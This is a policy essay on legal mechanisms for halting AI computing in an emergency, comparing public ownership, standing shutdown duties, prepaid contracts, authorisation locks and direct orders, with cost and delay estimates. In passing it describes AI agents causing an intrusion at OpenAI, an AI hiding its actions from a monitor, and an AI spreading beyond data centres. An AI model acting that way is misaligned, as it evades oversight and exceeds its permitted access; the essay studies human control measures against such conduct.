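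Public ownership would control dangerous work only if the law required developers to do that work on public machines. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies develops advanced AI. The government could then stop the most advanced training directly. But it would also control a very powerful technology, and could favour its own projects or use them against opponents.

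A government would spend less if it controlled the chips without owning them. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Owners could keep their chips but would lose much of their privacy. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sensitive information could leak under the treaty and that it could create some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think it less risky in that respect than the current course.

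### A standing duty to be able to halt

A company obligation requires oil firms to hold stocks before anyone needs them. A similar law could require compute owners to stay ready to halt by having someone on call day and night, a current record of their large customers, and a tested shutdown procedure.

Lawmakers required built-in controls on machines long before AI. Perez points out that in 1893 the US Congress required railways to fit continuous brakes so that an engineer could control a train's speed. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required AI developers and, in some circumstances, companies that operate large groups of chips to have shutdown capabilities.

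The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is narrower. It covers companies that operate and offer to others an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earns at least $500 million a year. It would not cover a company that only rents out chips. After an order, the operator would have to preserve the model's weights and its records and confirm that it had complied, which officials would verify by audit or inspection. The bill doesn't require drills, so officials might not discover that the switch doesn't work until they need it.

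Drills cost little compared with what the chips earn. If owners stopped 5% of the 400,000 chips for six hours twice a year, they would lose 240,000 chip-hours, worth $480,000. All 400,000 chips together earn about $7 billion a year. The authority should choose the date of each drill and the customers whose work is stopped, because a company could otherwise choose work that is easy to stop.

Perez provides some evidence for the duty from a database of AI incidents. Of 1,213 incidents, 972 (80%) involved no stop. In 632 of those, a stop was possible but either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing. For AI systems that act with little supervision, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. This supports a duty to build the ability first, but it is weak evidence about data centres because 23 of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots, and AI models did the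 initial classification.

The duty's main weakness is that a company able to halt can still refuse. The bill's maximum fine for defying an order, $20 million a day, is barely more than the $19.2 million in daily rent that an owner of all 400,000 chips would keep by refusing. A fine of $10 per chip-hour would come to $96 million a day for that owner and proportionally less for owners with fewer chips.

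Attackers could also exploit a shutdown system by forging an order to switch off a competitor's or a hospital's software. Perez therefore wants owners to verify the sender's identity and authority through a system that the AI cannot influence.

### Prepaid contracts

A government could adapt the ticket by paying a compute owner for the right to have named work stopped within, say, two hours. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet works on a related principle: airlines commit aircraft by contract and receive preference for military transport business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan Evacuation*.

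Consent removes many legal problems. The parties can agree in advance on the shutdown procedure, the compensation and the treatment of other customers. The National Science and Technology Council listed early, prenegotiated agreements among the main lessons of the pandemic effort. Contracts can also bind owners abroad. For example, the American government could pay the owner of a data centre in Norway to accept halt orders that it could not easily impose otherwise.

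Double pledging is a risk with oil tickets but would be harmless with halt orders, because a compute owner that promises the same halt to two governments can satisfy both by stopping once. A halt could, however, conflict with the owner's obligations to customers who have paid for uninterrupted service, so the law or their contracts would have to excuse the interruption.

If the standby fee were 1% of the rent, covering all 400,000 chips would cost $70 million a year. A 30-day halt would add $576 million in compensation for rent alone. This is expensive for a capacity the government may never use, but far cheaper than buying the chips.

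The contracts would probably fail to bind the owners that matter most, because a company close to a valuable breakthrough has the strongest reason not to sign, or to break the contract and pay damages. The response to the Conficker computer worm in 2008 relied on voluntary cooperation, and one participant quoted by Perez recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

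Incentives may work when there are weeks to negotiate, but they would be a poor way to stop a cyberattack already under way. Supporters could reply that compulsion has its own dangers. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests encouraging companies to move resources away from the riskiest research once AI passes a set threshold, partly because governments may regulate badly.

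### A lock on specified uses

The directive bans moving publicly owned fuel held in a shared tank without written authorisation. A compute law could apply the same rule to specified uses of compute. For example, it could bar a cloud company from starting a training run above 10²⁵ operations until both the developer's responsible officer and the authority had authorised it in writing.

If nobody acts, work continues under an ordinary order, whereas a lock keeps it off until someone approves it. Perez describes proposals to build such locks into chips, which would work only while a manufacturer or regulator kept renewing their licence. Barnett and colleagues rated such hardware controls as low in readiness, so an early version would have to rely on cloud companies' software and inspections.

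A lock stops existing work only when the current authorisation expires, unless the authority can cancel that authorisation early. If an emergency occurs at a random moment, the average wait is half the renewal period.

| Authorisation lasts | Average wait | Chip-hours used by 400,000 chips during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2 hours | 0.8 million |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 4.8 million |
| 7 days | 84 hours | 33.6 million |

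Short lock periods protect better against dangerous AI but carry other risks. For example, if the authority's computers failed for half a day, a four-hour lock would stop every run it covered.

The lock is the easiest design to abuse quietly, because an official can harm a company by not answering. It would also be hard to defend in a European court, which would ask whether a milder measure could work as well. Owners could cite the standing duty as an example, since it does not interfere with ordinary work.

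A narrower lock, covering only the transfer of training checkpoints out of a data centre, would be easier to justify. It would be closer to the oil rule, which applies to moving fuel rather than using it, and would make a halted run harder to continue abroad. The lock would have to be in place before the halt order, because copying a two-terabyte checkpoint takes about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. It would still be less secure than the oil rule, because a digital copy is much easier to hide than a shipload of diesel.

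### Direct orders modelled on consumption limits

Fuel rationing cuts consumption for everyone except priority users. An opinion article on illuminem applies this idea to AI, citing the oil shortages and speed limits of the 1970s and predicting quotas that would put defence ahead of uses such as TikTok.

A general order reaches owners that signed no contract, and it treats competitors alike. The German court objected in 1971 because the same rule affected direct rivals very differently. A halt order naming one developer could let its rivals overtake it, which would invite a similar complaint. A general order is also fairly easy to check. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 400,000 chips use 560 megawatts, so a real halt would show on electricity meters, provided inspectors also checked the site's own generators.

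A percentage cut, however, could allow a dangerous training run to continue. If the government orders owners to switch off half of the 400,000 chips and reserves 60,000 of the rest for priority users, 140,000 remain for everyone else. A developer that can outbid other customers could then continue a run on 100,000 chips. The order should therefore prohibit the dangerous activity itself, such as large training runs, and use a general power limit only when nobody can identify the source of the danger.

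Direct orders are the most obviously open to misuse, because a government could use one to stop a company that had criticised it. According to Perez, the US government disclosed no specific national security finding in the June episode. Perez would let an agency order compute providers to interrupt AI activity to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would identify the activity, give reasons, set conditions for restarting and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. Companies could get a prompt review.

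The AI Kill Switch Act has some of these protections. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days. The order would remain in force during that time. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. But the bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a company might remain shut down because nobody had decided to let it restart.

### The designs side by side

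| Design | Speed | Who can refuse | Main cost | How to check | Legal risk | Risk of abuse by government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Minutes, for its own chips only | Nobody, for its own chips | $1.25 billion per 40,000 chips | Count the chips it controls | Low, unless developers must use it | High if it controls the most advanced AI |
| Standing duty | About 2 hours after an order, if drills succeed | The owner, by paying a fine | Staff and drills | Unannounced drills | Fairly low | Low without a power to order halts |
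| Prepaid contract | As agreed | Any owner, by not signing or by breach | Fees and compensation | Paid test calls | Low | Low, since each halt costs money |
| Lock | Immediate for new work | Owners can evade it only by breaking the law | Delays to ordinary work | Job records and inspections | High if broad | High, since a refusal needs no emergency |
| Direct order | Hours to days, depending on preparation | Nobody lawfully, unless a court suspends it | Lost work, some of it harmless | Electricity and job records | Moderate to high | High unless orders expire quickly |

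### Where the chip-hours go

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. If 400,000 chips keep running for two hours after a minister signs a halt order, they work for 0.8 million chip-hours. If they run for 72 hours, they work for 28.8 million. The two-hour delay is for owners that have a standing duty and have practised. The 72-hour delay is for owners that have prepared nothing and receive a direct order from the government. The table divides both delays into steps, and all the times are assumptions.

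| Step | Standing duty with drills | Chip-hours (million) | Direct order without preparation | Chip-hours (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach someone at each owner who can act | 15 minutes | 0.1 | 12 hours | 4.8 |
| Verify the order and settle what it means | 15 minutes | 0.1 | 24 hours | 9.6 |
| Identify the work it covers | 30 minutes | 0.2 | 24 hours | 9.6 |
| Save records and stop the work | 1 hour | 0.4 | 12 hours | 4.8 |
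| Total | 2 hours | 0.8 | 72 hours | 28.8 |

The calculation assumes that all the chips run at full speed until the end of the last step. If owners stopped them at a steady rate during that step, the totals would fall to 0.6 million and 26.4 million.

Two thirds of the longer delay comes from interpreting the order and finding the jobs it covers. A standard form for orders and an up-to-date list of large jobs would shorten both steps, and neither needs new technology. A list of emergency contacts alone would save less than 5 million chip-hours.

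At the chip speed assumed in the earlier training example, 28.8 million chip-hours allow about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, two fifths of the training computation that would bring a model under one of the American bills. In two hours, the chips could do about 1% of that computation. A three-day delay may therefore be tolerable at the start of a month-long training run but serious near its end. If a finished model is attacking computer systems, even two hours may be too long.

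Gaps in coverage can matter as much as speed. If 40,000 chips escape the order for 30 days, perhaps because their owner moved the work abroad, they also do 28.8 million chip-hours of work. Court delays can be worse, since all 400,000 chips would do 96 million chip-hours of work if a judge suspended the order for ten days.

The example also leaves out the time the government may need to find out whom to address. Perez recounts that in July 2026 Hugging Face stopped an intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI took four days to trace it to OpenAI's own AI agents. A standing duty or a direct order would have shortened that search only if the owners' records had helped investigators find the source.

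### The case for grid and financial powers

A critic could say that oil law is the wrong model. It is designed to deliver a scarce product over weeks, whereas grid operators and financial regulators have powers to halt activity quickly. Grid operators can order utilities to cut demand within minutes, and some large electricity users agree to interruptions in return for lower prices. American stock exchanges generally pause trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7% in a day, and the securities regulator can suspend trading in a single share for up to ten business days.

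Nobody appears to have published a full comparison of these powers with halt orders for AI. Barnett and colleagues discuss stock markets and power grids for other purposes. They want automatic safeguards to keep AI from causing chain reactions in either, and they list shutting down parts of the grid as a last resort against an AI that has spread beyond data centres. Perez discusses escalators, chemical plants, railways and the grounding of aircraft. Chemical plants are a useful comparison because operators have to shut them down in the right order. Order matters in a data centre too, because cutting the power first may destroy the records investigators need.

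*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites an example from health law, the World Health Organization's emergency committee, as a precedent for how countries could quickly coordinate to suspend risky experiments, halt the use of AI models and freeze money.

The critic is right about the order itself. A drafter should copy the speed of the grid and the short, fixed duration of a trading suspension, not the IEA's timetable. Automatic triggers would be harder to copy because AI danger has no agreed measure, whereas a share index and a grid's frequency are single numbers that everyone can measure. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an order after unintended AI conduct had killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. Those harms can be measured, but only after they have happened. The Act also lists earlier signs, such as an AI hiding its actions from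 a monitor, but officials would have to judge whether these had occurred.

Oil law is more useful for the years between emergencies. It has rules on how small and large firms share the burden, when a company may delegate its duty, what inspectors may see, and who pays. A law based only on trading halts would leave most of those questions open.

### Combining the designs

A government needs both the standing duty and the direct order, because the duty gives owners the ability to halt and the order gives the government the authority to require it. The duty could come first, since it costs little and restricts little ordinary work, but the government should obtain the power to give orders before an emergency. Cohen and Patel (2024), in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*, describe an exercise in which 20 experts, mostly from government, discussed using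 the planned computing reserve after a gas spill and a volcanic eruption. They found that a lack of legal authority would be a major obstacle and recommended resolving it before a crisis. The exercise was about supplying computing power, but a halt would leave even less time to fix the law.

Contracts could extend this combination to owners abroad. Paying domestic companies just to obey the law would waste money, so their contracts should pay for something extra, such as a halt in 20 minutes instead of two hours. The narrow lock on moving checkpoints would also fit, because it helps keep an order effective. A broad lock on training would make more sense in an international agreement, since developers would have a reason to leave a country that adopted it alone.

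A small public reserve of compute could keep essential services running during a halt. The body that runs it should not also decide which private companies to stop, because those companies might be its competitors.

An oil release can begin with voluntary steps, but in an AI emergency the government would have to stop the work first and settle compensation afterwards.
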